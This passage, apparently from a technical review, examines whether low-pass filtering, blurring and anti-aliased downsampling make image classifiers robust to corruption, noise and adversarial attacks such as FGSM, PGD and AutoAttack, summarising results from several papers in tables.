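The ten-point gain for ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet is far larger than any Zhang measured with BlurPool. But the networks with the usual downsampling are PyTorch's pretrained models, so differences in training code could account for part of the gain, as in the BlurPool comparisons.

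The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence because all the networks share one training recipe. In the three ResNets, cropping raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.7 to 2.7 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, so the gain isn't just a by-product of a better classifier. But the gain may depend on the recipe. Grabinski and colleagues had earlier trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for longer and with weaker weight decay. In that network, cropping raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 74.4% to 74.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.7%. They concluded that removing aliasing doesn't make a network robust without adversarial training.

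Neither group tested BlurPool on corrupted images in these experiments, so there is no fair comparison between blurring and cropping under corruption.

FrequencyLowCut and ASAP both prevent aliasing during downsampling, but ASAP's window also roughly halves the remaining white noise, from 0.25σ² to 0.13σ². If lower variance were the main source of robustness, ASAP should be clearly ahead. It scored higher on corrupted images in all nine rows, but only by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and less ringing could also explain that difference.

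Even these networks still contain aliasing, because cropping addresses only the subsampling step. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba treat max pooling over a K × K window as uneven sampling, because the position of the value it picks varies from window to window. They therefore blur the map down to a frequency of π/K both before and after taking the maximum. Cropping after the maximum doesn't address the aliasing from this uneven sampling or the frequencies that each ReLU creates.

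### Which predictions held

The aliasing explanation also predicts that blurring should help only just before downsampling, whereas if the gain came from steadier features, blurring should help anywhere in the network. Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments support the aliasing explanation on this point. Blurring only where the resolution halves raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy, while blurring after every convolution lowered it.

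On corrupted images, the evidence favours less aliasing as the source of the gain, since cropping captured nearly all of ASAP's gain without weakening any frequency that the smaller map can hold. The source of the gains on clean images is less clear. Removing aliasing exactly brought the predicted stability under shifts but no more accuracy than a blur did. The ensemble view correctly predicted larger gains with dropout, but it doesn't explain why wider kernels did worse or why calibration so often suffered. Park and Kim's lasting contribution is probably the finding that a blur's value depends on which activation comes before it, which holds whether or not neighbouring features form an ensemble.

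## Does blurring the image itself work as well?

Blurring a photograph before it enters a network is simpler than changing the network, but it removes fine detail along with fine noise, before any layer can detect that detail. How much this loss matters depends on how the network was trained. Researchers may blur only the test images for an already trained network, train and test a network on blurred images, or train it on a mixture of sharp and blurred ones. All three are called low-pass filtering, but success with one is weak evidence that the others will work.

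### What an input blur destroys

The usual choice is a Gaussian blur, whose kernel is a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels. Its frequency response is

H(ω) = exp(−σ²ω²/2).

With σ = 2.5, the blur keeps 73% of a wave's amplitude at 0.1π, 6% at 0.3π and 0.04% at 0.5π. After blurring, a black-to-white pattern at 0.5π would vary by only about a tenth of a grey level, so rounding to whole grey levels would erase it.

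The same blur keeps about half the variance of a 224-pixel photograph with an exact 1/f² spectrum, but only 1.3% of the variance of white noise. This greatly raises the overall ratio of image to noise, but leaves the ratio at each frequency unchanged. The blur helps by weakening the frequencies where noise dominates, and by removing noise that later downsampling would fold into lower frequencies.

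A blur inside the network comes after some detection, so a first-layer filter and a ReLU can record fine stripes in a form that survives the blur. Blurring the image first turns a patch of one-pixel-wide stripes plain grey, so no later layer can detect them.

An input blur also comes too early to remove high frequencies that arise inside the network. Park and Kim found that dropout adds high-frequency noise to the feature maps at the end of the first stage, where their smoothing layer removes it.

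### Blurring only the test images

A network trained on sharp photographs loses accuracy when the test images are blurred. Blurring removes the same detail however noisy the image is, but its benefit grows with the noise, so it should improve accuracy overall only above a certain noise level.

Two early studies found such a threshold. When Heravi and colleagues smoothed noisy CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell if the noise's standard deviation was 10 or less and rose if it was 15 or more. They attribute the loss to the small size of the images, in which smoothing removes important details. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016) reports a similar test with an AlexNet fine-tuned on photographs of flowers and pets. A very light blur, with a 3 × 3 kernel and σ = 0.5, helped once the variance of the noise exceeded 10 (a standard deviation of about 3), but it lowered accuracy on images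 without noise.

### Blurring and human-like mistakes

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, also blurred test images for trained networks, but to see whether the networks would behave more like people. They started with Imagen, an image generator that earlier researchers had turned into a classifier. Its mistakes resembled human mistakes more closely than any other model's did, and those researchers suggested that learning to generate images might be the reason. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes frequencies above about 0.29π from a 224-pixel image.

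They tested this explanation on the model-vs-human benchmark. It contains photographs from 16 broad categories with distortions such as added noise and inverted colours, along with sketches, silhouettes and other altered images. Its human data come from people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Some images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture.

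Error consistency measures whether a model and a person get the same images right and wrong. If p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, then

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The main model was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained to match images with captions, and its weights did not change. The table compares it with Imagen and the average person. Accuracy is given as a percentage over all the benchmark's altered images.

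| Model or observer | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71 |
| ViT-H-14, unfiltered | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78 |
| ViT-H-14, shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75 |
| ViT-H-14, Gaussian blur with σ = 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72 |
| ViT-H-14, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73 |

A plain blur therefore gave the transformer the same shape bias as people and halved the gap between Imagen's error consistency and the human figure. With a stronger blur, shape bias kept rising but error consistency began to fall. Wolff and colleagues made the learned filter by adjusting the strength of each frequency to maximise agreement with people, and it was also low-pass. Its score is probably slightly too high, because they fitted and tested it on the same images.

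They repeated the test with other OpenCLIP models and with several networks trained on labels, including a ResNet-101 and an EfficientNet. Shape bias and error consistency rose in almost all of them, most strongly in OpenCLIP transformers with small patches. With σ = 3, the ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.8 without retraining.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the result to human contrast sensitivity, which describes how faint a striped pattern of a given fineness can be before people stop seeing it. For images shown for 200 milliseconds, sensitivity falls as detail gets finer. The Gaussian that best fits this curve has a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that gave the best error consistency. Filtering with the sensitivity curve itself gave 0.365, practically the same as the best Gaussian. The explanation is plausible for brief viewing, but the fit gives most weight to low frequencies,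 where photographs have most of their power, so it only weakly tests the match at high frequencies.

Part of the rise in agreement may come simply from the drop in accuracy. If a model is right 78% of the time and a person 72%, κ cannot exceed 0.84, whereas equal accuracies allow it to reach 1. Blurring lowered the transformer's accuracy to the human level and so raised this ceiling by about a fifth. Agreement rose by about a third, so the ceiling is unlikely to account for all of it. (The benchmark calculates κ separately for each distortion, so this comparison is only rough.)

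A network can become more human-like, in that it makes the mistakes people make, without becoming more robust to noise. In this experiment, the blur that made the transformer most human-like lowered its accuracy on altered images by six points. Wolff and colleagues argue that accuracy and similarity to people must conflict beyond a certain point, because a classifier that is always right cannot share anyone's errors. They report accuracy only as an average over all the distortions, so the blur may still have helped on the images with added noise.

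### Training and testing on blurred images

Training a network on blurred images removes the mismatch between training and testing, and the network learns to use the detail that remains. Yin and colleagues trained networks this way, with a low-pass filter on the input. On ImageNet, their network was about four points more accurate than the ordinary network under Gaussian noise and about five points less accurate on clean images.

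Bernhard and colleagues trained a series of networks on CIFAR-10 images, keeping only a square of low frequencies at the center of each image's spectrum. The smaller the square, the less the network reacted to high-frequency waves. One of the squares was 12 × 12 cells in a 32 × 32 spectrum, which keeps frequencies up to about 0.38π and 14% of the energy of white noise.

This robustness may be partly a result of how the test was set up. Bernhard and colleagues kept the filter in front of the network in their tests with adversarial perturbations, but they don't specify whether they did so for the heat maps. If they did, the network could not have reacted to waves outside the square, because the filter would have removed them.

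Without the filter, the result would mean that the network itself had become insensitive to high frequencies, but training on blurred images does not guarantee this. In a linear model, if a frequency never occurs in training, its weight stays at its initial value, apart from any weight decay. A small convolutional kernel has too few weights to set its response to each frequency separately, so when it learns to detect coarse edges, it also learns to respond somewhat to fine ones.

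How much filtering reduces clean accuracy depends on the dataset. As the filter becomes stricter, Bernhard and colleagues find that accuracy falls much more slowly on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. They show this only in a chart, but in the closest comparison with a figure for CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues' filter lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

### Training on a mixture

Mixing blurred images into the training set mainly makes a network more tolerant of blur, though it is also meant to preserve accuracy on sharp images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the images blurred, repeating each setting ten times. Blurring 5% of the training images gave most of the improvement on blurred test images. As the share of blurred images grew, the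 loss on clean images generally rose, and it was highest with the strongest blur (σ = 2).

Tolerance of blur does not seem to carry over to noise. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) started with a transformer trained on ordinary images and fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 blurred or noisy ones. The copies tuned on blur improved on blurred images but barely changed on noisy ones, and those tuned on noise barely changed on blurred ones. This makes sense because blur removes fine detail, while noise adds false detail that the network must learn to ignore.

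Filtering the training images can reduce robustness to noise. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020) examines networks trained on photographs that software had restyled as paintings. Removing the highest frequencies from these images made no visible difference, but it made the networks significantly less robust to noise. The restyling had apparently left faint high-frequency traces that had an effect similar to training with added noise. The filter had much less effect on networks trained on real paintings.

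Tolerance of blur helps against noise if the test images are blurred too, because blurring removes much of the noise and the network can handle the blurred images that result. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023), in *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on a mix of sharp images and images blurred by random amounts. They then added FGSM perturbations to the test images and applied a Gaussian filter. The table gives some of their accuracies in percent, with perturbation strength as a share of the full brightness range. SimConvNet is their own small network, with about 915,000 weights, and Natural Images is a set of 6,899 photographs in eight categories.

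| Network and images | Strength | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimConvNet, Natural Images | 5% | 20.6 | 91.3 |
| SimConvNet, hand gestures | 5% | 73.8 | 94.7 |
| SimConvNet, hand gestures | 20% | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| EfficientNet-B3, Natural Images | 10% | 81.4 | 99.6 |
| EfficientNet-B3, ImageNet | 20% | 48.1 | 72.0 |

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok say the method gives up some overall accuracy to improve accuracy on perturbed images. They call the loss on clean images slight but give no figure. Stronger perturbations needed a wider filter, but too wide a filter removed features the network needed. On the hand gestures, once the perturbation exceeded 3% of the brightness range, the filter helped a network trained only on sharp images more than one trained on blurred images.

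These gains are hard to generalize to ordinary noise, because FGSM was the only disturbance tested. The images were also perturbed before they were filtered, and an attacker who accounted for the filter might do much better.

### Training a network to rely on chosen frequencies

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether relying more on lower frequencies makes a network robust at all. (This is Zhenan Shao, not the Shao whose noise recipe Park and Kim use.) They began with networks trained to match brain scans of people looking at photographs. Networks matched to later stages of the visual system resisted adversarial perturbations better and relied less on frequencies between 0.5π and π. Across these networks and their controls, robustness correlated with reliance on the lowest frequencies (0.87) and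 more strongly with reliance on a middle band from 0.25π to 0.5π (0.98), which earlier research had found critical for human object recognition.

Shao and colleagues tested whether the frequencies caused the robustness by training ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet categories, with 30% or 50% of the training images replaced by filtered versions. One filter kept the middle band, and another kept only waves of fewer than 3.5 cycles per image, or about 0.03π. The other two were a Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 and a mixture of Gaussian blurs of different widths. The test images were ordinary photographs with PGD perturbations of 1 to 7 grey levels. In five training runs per setting, none of the four filters made the networks more robust than the baseline.

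Shao and colleagues suggest that filtering makes the frequencies it removes less available in training but does nothing to discourage the network from using them. The remaining sharp images still contain fine detail that predicts the label, and the network keeps using it.

Scrambling the phases had a stronger effect than blurring the image. It keeps the strength of every wave in the image but randomises the starting points of the waves outside the chosen frequency band, so fine detail is still present but carries no information about the object.

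The two-frequency linear classifier shows why scrambling the high frequencies should work better than deleting them. Its high frequency had a weight of 10, a class difference of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Deleting that frequency from half the training images lowers the best linear weight only to 8.9, because the useful signal and the variance shrink by nearly the same proportion. Randomising its sign in half the images lowers the weight to 4.2, because half the signal disappears while the variance stays, so the scrambled detail in effect acts as noise with the same spectrum as the photograph.

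Even with scrambling, networks steered towards low frequencies were at best modestly more robust than the baseline. Networks steered towards both bands were less robust, and so were those steered towards the middle band alone, despite the near-perfect correlation in the brain-matched networks. In a separate comparison with matched training, two of the low-frequency networks had shifted their reliance towards low frequencies about two and four times as far as the brain-matched networks had. One of the two outperformed none of the brain-matched networks. The other only equalled a network that was matched to a later visual area and had barely shifted its reliance on low frequencies.

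Shao and colleagues conclude that a shift in the frequencies a network relies on is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like features and itself contributes little to robustness. They tested only adversarial perturbations, so their result does not rule out a benefit against random noise. But it weakens the common inference that, because robust networks rely on low frequencies, making a network rely on them will make it robust.

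Bernhard and colleagues had already found that the outcome depends on the images. They trained networks on sharp images with an added penalty,

λ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖²,

where f gives the logits, x_low is the low-pass version of image x and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the network to give the same answer with and without fine detail. Against PGD perturbations of up to about 8 grey levels, the best SVHN network classified 41% of images correctly, and clean accuracy on SVHN stayed between 93% and 96%. On CIFAR-10 and on a ten-category version of ImageNet, the same penalty gave no robustness at all, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as low as 74%.

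## Does low-pass filtering protect against adversarial attacks?

Low-pass filtering alone gives little protection against an attacker who can compute the network's gradient. Filters help more in networks also trained on adversarial images, though part of that benefit comes from more stable training. Two recent papers report much larger gains without adversarial training, but the credibility of those gains depends on the attacks used to test them.

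### Why robustness to noise does not carry over

Weak white noise with standard deviation σ typically changes the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by σ‖g‖, where g is the gap's gradient with respect to the pixels and ‖g‖ = √(Σgᵢ²). Most of the noise's effect cancels out because the changes to some pixels widen the gap while others shrink it. FGSM changes every pixel by ε in the direction that shrinks the gap, so the effects add up and the gap shrinks by ε Σ|gᵢ|.

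A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the gradient's values follow a bell curve, an attack with ε = σ moves the gap about 310 times as far as typical noise does. If noise of 30 grey levels is just enough to close the gap, an attack needs only about a tenth of a grey level. A filter that halves the gradient doubles both figures, to 60 grey levels for noise and a fifth of a grey level for the attack. The network then tolerates much more noise, but the attack is still invisible.

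A network is not linear over 30 grey levels, so the factor of 310 is only a rough guide. Measurements still show a very large difference. Yin and colleagues needed waves of about 18 grey levels to push a ResNet-50 below 30% accuracy on ImageNet. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, reduced a similar network to 28.2% with PGD, changing each pixel by at most a quarter of a grey level. (This is Rulin Shao, not Zhenan Shao.)

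The attacker can also choose the perturbation's frequencies. A low-pass filter in front of the network replaces the gradient g with Pg, the part of g at the frequencies that pass. If the perturbation's total energy is limited, the most damaging perturbation is proportional to Pg, so it has no energy at the frequencies the filter would remove. The filter reduces the effects of noise and of the attack by the same factor, ‖Pg‖/‖g‖, so the attacker's advantage over noise does not change.

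### Perturbations split by frequency

Shao and colleagues measured which frequencies of a perturbation reduce accuracy. They ran 40 steps of PGD against ImageNet networks and took the discrete cosine transform of each resulting perturbation, which splits it into waves much as the Fourier transform does. They then kept either a 32 × 32 block of low frequencies, up to about 0.14π, or a 192 × 192 block of high ones, and added the result to the clean image. The table gives accuracies in percent for a perturbation limit of 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels.

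| Network | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 64.7 | 50.6 | 10.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 44.0 | 6.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 9.9 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0 | 80.4 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 77.9 | 14.4 | 2.6 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 62.7 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet50-swsl | 81.2 | 73.7 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

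In the convolutional networks (the last three rows), the high-frequency part caused nearly all the damage. Plain vision transformers resisted it much better, but those that took their input features from a ResNet did not. High frequencies here start at 0.14π, so they include the band near 0.3π where Park and Kim found ResNet-50 weakest.

The attacker in this test did not know about the filter, so the results don't show that low-pass filtering is enough to make a convolutional network safe. PGD optimised the whole perturbation, and Shao and colleagues removed frequencies only afterwards, so the low-frequency column shows accuracy against only the part of the attack that remained. Raising the perturbation limit from about 2.5 to 25 grey levels increased ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy in that column from 59.0% to 61.5%. An attacker who worked within the low frequencies from the start would be very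 unlikely to do worse with a limit ten times as large.

Some evidence suggests that such an attacker would succeed. On ViT-L/16, the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the attack did almost equal damage, even though the low block holds only 2% of the frequencies and the high block 73%. An attack confined to low frequencies could also use its whole budget there. The test in which Ziyadinov and Tereshonok measured large gains has the same weakness as this one.

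### Blurring and cropping after ordinary training

Attacks test a filter more fairly when it is built into the network, because the attack's gradient can then pass through it. Park and Kim attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without spatial smoothing. With smoothing, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 30.3% under FGSM, from 7.5% to 9.0% under PGD, and from 76.0% to 76.9% on clean images. PGD still made the smoothed network misclassify 88.2% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 90.1% for the network without smoothing.

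Smoothing helped most against FGSM perturbations at frequencies of 0.3π and above, as expected of a low-pass filter. Against PGD, dropout at test time helped more, raising accuracy to 12.2%, and smoothing then added another 1.5 points. However, dropout's randomness makes an attacker's gradient less reliable, so its gain is harder to interpret than the gain from smoothing.

The two pooling layers that crop the spectrum, FrequencyLowCut and ASAP, seem far more effective until the attack gets stronger. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* reports ImageNet results for FGSM and for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with each pixel changed by at most one grey level. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50, in percent.

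| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 75.9 | 36.0 | 0.07 |
| FrequencyLowCut | 77.1 | 59.1 | 0.53 |
| ASAP | 77.1 | 57.7 | 0.67 |

Cropping raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points under FGSM but by about half a point under APGD, where none of the five architectures tested exceeded 1.4%. The paper presents these networks as natively more robust, and their APGD accuracy did rise severalfold, but a network that misclassifies more than 98% of attacked images offers no useful protection.

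On CIFAR-10, ASAP raised accuracy under APGD by 1.9 to 2.7 points in three networks and lowered it by 0.8 points in the fourth. FrequencyLowCut raised accuracy in two of these networks and lowered it by about 3 points in the other two. The attack must have been mild, since networks with the usual downsampling still classified 69% to 76% of images correctly.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

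An attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the size limit, or because the search missed one. FGSM and PGD search by following the gradient, so a defence can stop them through gradient masking, which makes the gradient unreliable without removing the harmful perturbations.

Rounding pixels to a few brightness levels is a simple example. The rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can round as usual when computing the network's output but compute the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

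Random noise inside a defence causes a different problem, because each gradient reflects a single draw of noise that will not recur. Attackers address this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT).

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for the finding that attackers can get past filters on the input by approximating the filters' gradients. With a plain blur, attackers don't need to approximate, because the blur is linear and they can compute the gradient through it exactly.

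An adaptive evaluation assumes the attacker knows the whole defence. The attack has to go through every filter, average over any randomness and approximate any step that has no useful gradient. It also has to run for enough steps. In tests by Xie and colleagues, one network's accuracy fell from 55.7% after 10 steps of PGD to 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000.

Attacks that use no gradients and perturbations made on a different network can help expose gradient masking. Comparing the results of different attacks also helps, since PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and attacks with a larger perturbation limit should do at least as much as those with a smaller one.

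AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. It includes two versions of APGD, as well as Square Attack, which changes the image by random search and needs only the network's outputs. AutoAttack uses the same attacks against every defence, so it can miss a weakness that an attack designed for a particular defence would find.

### Filters with adversarial training

A filter is more likely to help if the network is trained adversarially, because the surrounding layers then learn from perturbations computed with the filter in place. Xie and colleagues noticed that a perturbation hardly visible in the image produces strong false activations in the feature maps, so they added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152. Each block filters the feature map, passes the result through a 1 × 1 convolution and adds it back to the unfiltered map.

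Their best filter, non-local means, replaces each value with a weighted average over the whole feature map, giving similar features the most weight. One version of it is equivalent to self-attention. They trained on PGD perturbations of up to 16 grey levels and tested at the same limit, with attacks that backpropagated through the filter blocks. The ImageNet accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

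| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152 with non-local means | 65.3 | 55.7 | 45.5 | 42.6 |

The blocks raised accuracy by three to four points under attack and by three on clean images. Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, which left accuracy on clean images far below the 78.9% that the same ResNet-152 reached after ordinary training. The attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder to reach than the nearest one, so other attacks at 16 grey levels could lower these scores.

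A network with a plain 3 × 3 mean filter instead of non-local means also beat the unmodified network under PGD. It beat a control that had the 1 × 1 convolution but no filter, so the extra weights do not explain the gain. Against perturbations made on other networks, the local filters (mean, median and bilateral) scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the control's 44.1%. Xie and colleagues report the mean-filter network's clean accuracy only after ordinary training, where it matched the unmodified network at 78.9%.

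These averages do not reduce the resolution, so their benefit cannot come from preventing aliasing during downsampling. The benefit also depends heavily on the rest of the block. Removing the 1 × 1 convolution lowered accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%, below that of the network with no filter, and removing the path that carries the unfiltered map made training fail.

FrequencyLowCut and ASAP also help against catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure in adversarial training that leaves a network resistant to FGSM but with almost no accuracy under PGD. It can happen when a network is trained on single-step FGSM perturbations to avoid PGD, which makes training several times slower. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* tests whether cropping prevents this failure on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD,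 averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Usual downsampling | FrequencyLowCut | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.9 → 21.1 | 79.8 → 32.2 | 79.6 → 32.7 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 79.4 → 23.4 | 82.9 → 29.7 | 83.6 → 37.6 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 77.9 → 32.5 | 80.0 → 33.2 | 79.9 → 33.2 |

The 11-point gain for ResNet-18 probably comes from one failed run among the three with the usual downsampling. The standard deviation over those runs was 14.9 points, about what two runs near 32% and one near zero would give. The two successful runs would then have been about as robust as those with cropping. In the pre-activation network, where the spread was small and no run seems to have failed, cropping added only 0.7 points.

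Cropping did not always prevent the failure either, since FrequencyLowCut's results for Wide ResNet-50 varied by 11.8 points, while ASAP's varied by at most 0.6 points in any network. The main benefit is therefore faster and more reliable training, plus up to four points of clean accuracy. The paper reports that the Fourier transforms double the training time, while more elaborate adversarial training multiplies it by at least eight. It also reports that ordinary blurring, which leaves some aliasing, does not prevent catastrophic overfitting.

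### A larger first layer

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani claim in *First Line of Defense* (AAAI, 2025) that changing only a network's first layer makes it substantially robust without adversarial training. In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, they enlarge that layer's kernel from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, increase the number of filters from 16 to 256, and then apply 5 × 5 max pooling at every position.

The limit in the following tests was one grey level. Each cell gives the ordinary network's accuracy in percent, followed by the modified network's.

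| Network and images | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3 → 83.1 | 27.0 → 60.0 | 12.4 → 55.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 → 80.4 | 54.9 → 63.1 | 43.8 → 60.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 → 87.1 | 52.2 → 66.2 | 42.2 → 62.3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.3 → 54.9 | 3.8 → 26.4 | 1.0 → 21.6 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 77.9 → 62.2 | 20.7 → 44.4 | 10.9 → 41.1 |
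| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 69.7 → 61.0 | 31.8 → 35.2 | 24.1 → 28.1 |

The layer lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 16 points. The attacks were also limited to smaller perturbations than the eight grey levels more common on CIFAR-10, so these results are weak evidence of robustness at the usual strength. The smaller limit also makes the comparison with adversarial training uneven. The paper's adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 36.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.1% for the new layer, but it had trained against perturbations of eight grey levels, which lowered its clean accuracy to 70.3%.

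The attacks used the gradient of the complete network, including the new layer, but Suresh and colleagues report none designed specifically against that layer. In five of their seven tests of the layer, one step of FGSM did slightly more damage than 40 steps of PGD. This can be a sign of gradient masking, but the differences are at most 1.3 points, and a single step may be nearly the best attack at one grey level. AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, lowered accuracy by only another three to seven points. The gain at one grey level is therefore probably real, but a dedicated attack might reduce it.

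It's less clear that the layer works as a noise filter. Suresh and colleagues find that it weakens high frequencies, but max pooling is not a low-pass filter, and it alone raised ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD from 27.2% to 45.4%. The larger kernel alone gave 45.5%, and the extra filters alone gave 29.9%. Suresh and colleagues measure denoising by dividing the perturbation's size after the first residual block by the input image's peak value, so smaller activations alone would raise the score. Under Gaussian noise of 16 grey levels, the layer helped ResNet-20 but lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 75.1% to 67.1%.

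Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that on ImageNet the layer gives no robustness by itself. With single-step adversarial training, the modified ResNet-50 reached 53.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 61.7% on clean images. The ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarial training reached 42.4% under FGSM but only 1.05% under AutoAttack, which looks like catastrophic overfitting. As with cropping, much of the difference may therefore come from avoiding a failed training run.

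### Noise followed by bilateral filters

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to each image and then applies a bilateral filter several times before the image enters the network, during both training and testing. The bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels but gives less weight to those of a different brightness or colour, so it smooths flat areas and preserves edges.

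They argue that noise and filtering stop different attacks. Noise moves a perturbed image out of a harmful region if that region is thin, while a filter pulls the image back towards the original, which works best when the harmful region is not too close to the original. Their proof assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, which they admit no real filter does.

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of an EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, under attacks that change pixels by at most about eight grey levels. The ordinary attack computes each gradient from a single draw of noise, while the EoT attack averages gradients over multiple draws.

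| Processing | Clean | Ordinary attack | EoT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5 | 28.1 | 15.1 |

Averaging over the noise roughly halves the robustness, so much of the apparent protection came from unreliable gradients. The remaining robustness is still far above zero, and the filter contributes about seven points of it, although the filter alone provides almost none. The network tested here was weak, with 74.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with the 92.3% that Suresh and colleagues report for their EfficientNet-B0.

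On a ten-category version of ImageNet, with the attack limited to changes of about four grey levels, the filter helped little when noise was also added. Accuracy under the EoT attack was 11.5% with no processing, 28.1% with the filter, 36.1% with noise and 37.1% with both. Clean accuracy was 87.9% with no processing and 86.6% with both.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence, TABPDA, which computes perturbations on filtered images without added noise. On the ten-category set, TABPDA did less damage than the ordinary attack to every version of the network. Even the version without any processing kept 16.1% accuracy under TABPDA, compared with 10.9% under the ordinary attack. Withstanding TABPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the EoT results are the better guide.

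Their strongest results again come from adversarial training. A Wide ResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs scored 61.6% under AutoAttack without noise or filtering, and 69.6% with both. The version of AutoAttack that averages over noise reduced this to 67.2%, still a gain of 5.6 points, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.7 points. Their largest network scored 74.3% under standard AutoAttack, ahead of the previous best of 73.7%, and used about 35% as much computation to train. Under the averaging version it scored 73.0%, slightly behind the earlier network, which has no noise to average over. The earlier network is also more accurate on clean images, at 93.7% compared with 90.1%.

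Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking by the bilateral filter explains part of the gain at larger perturbations, because that gain shrinks under TABPDA.
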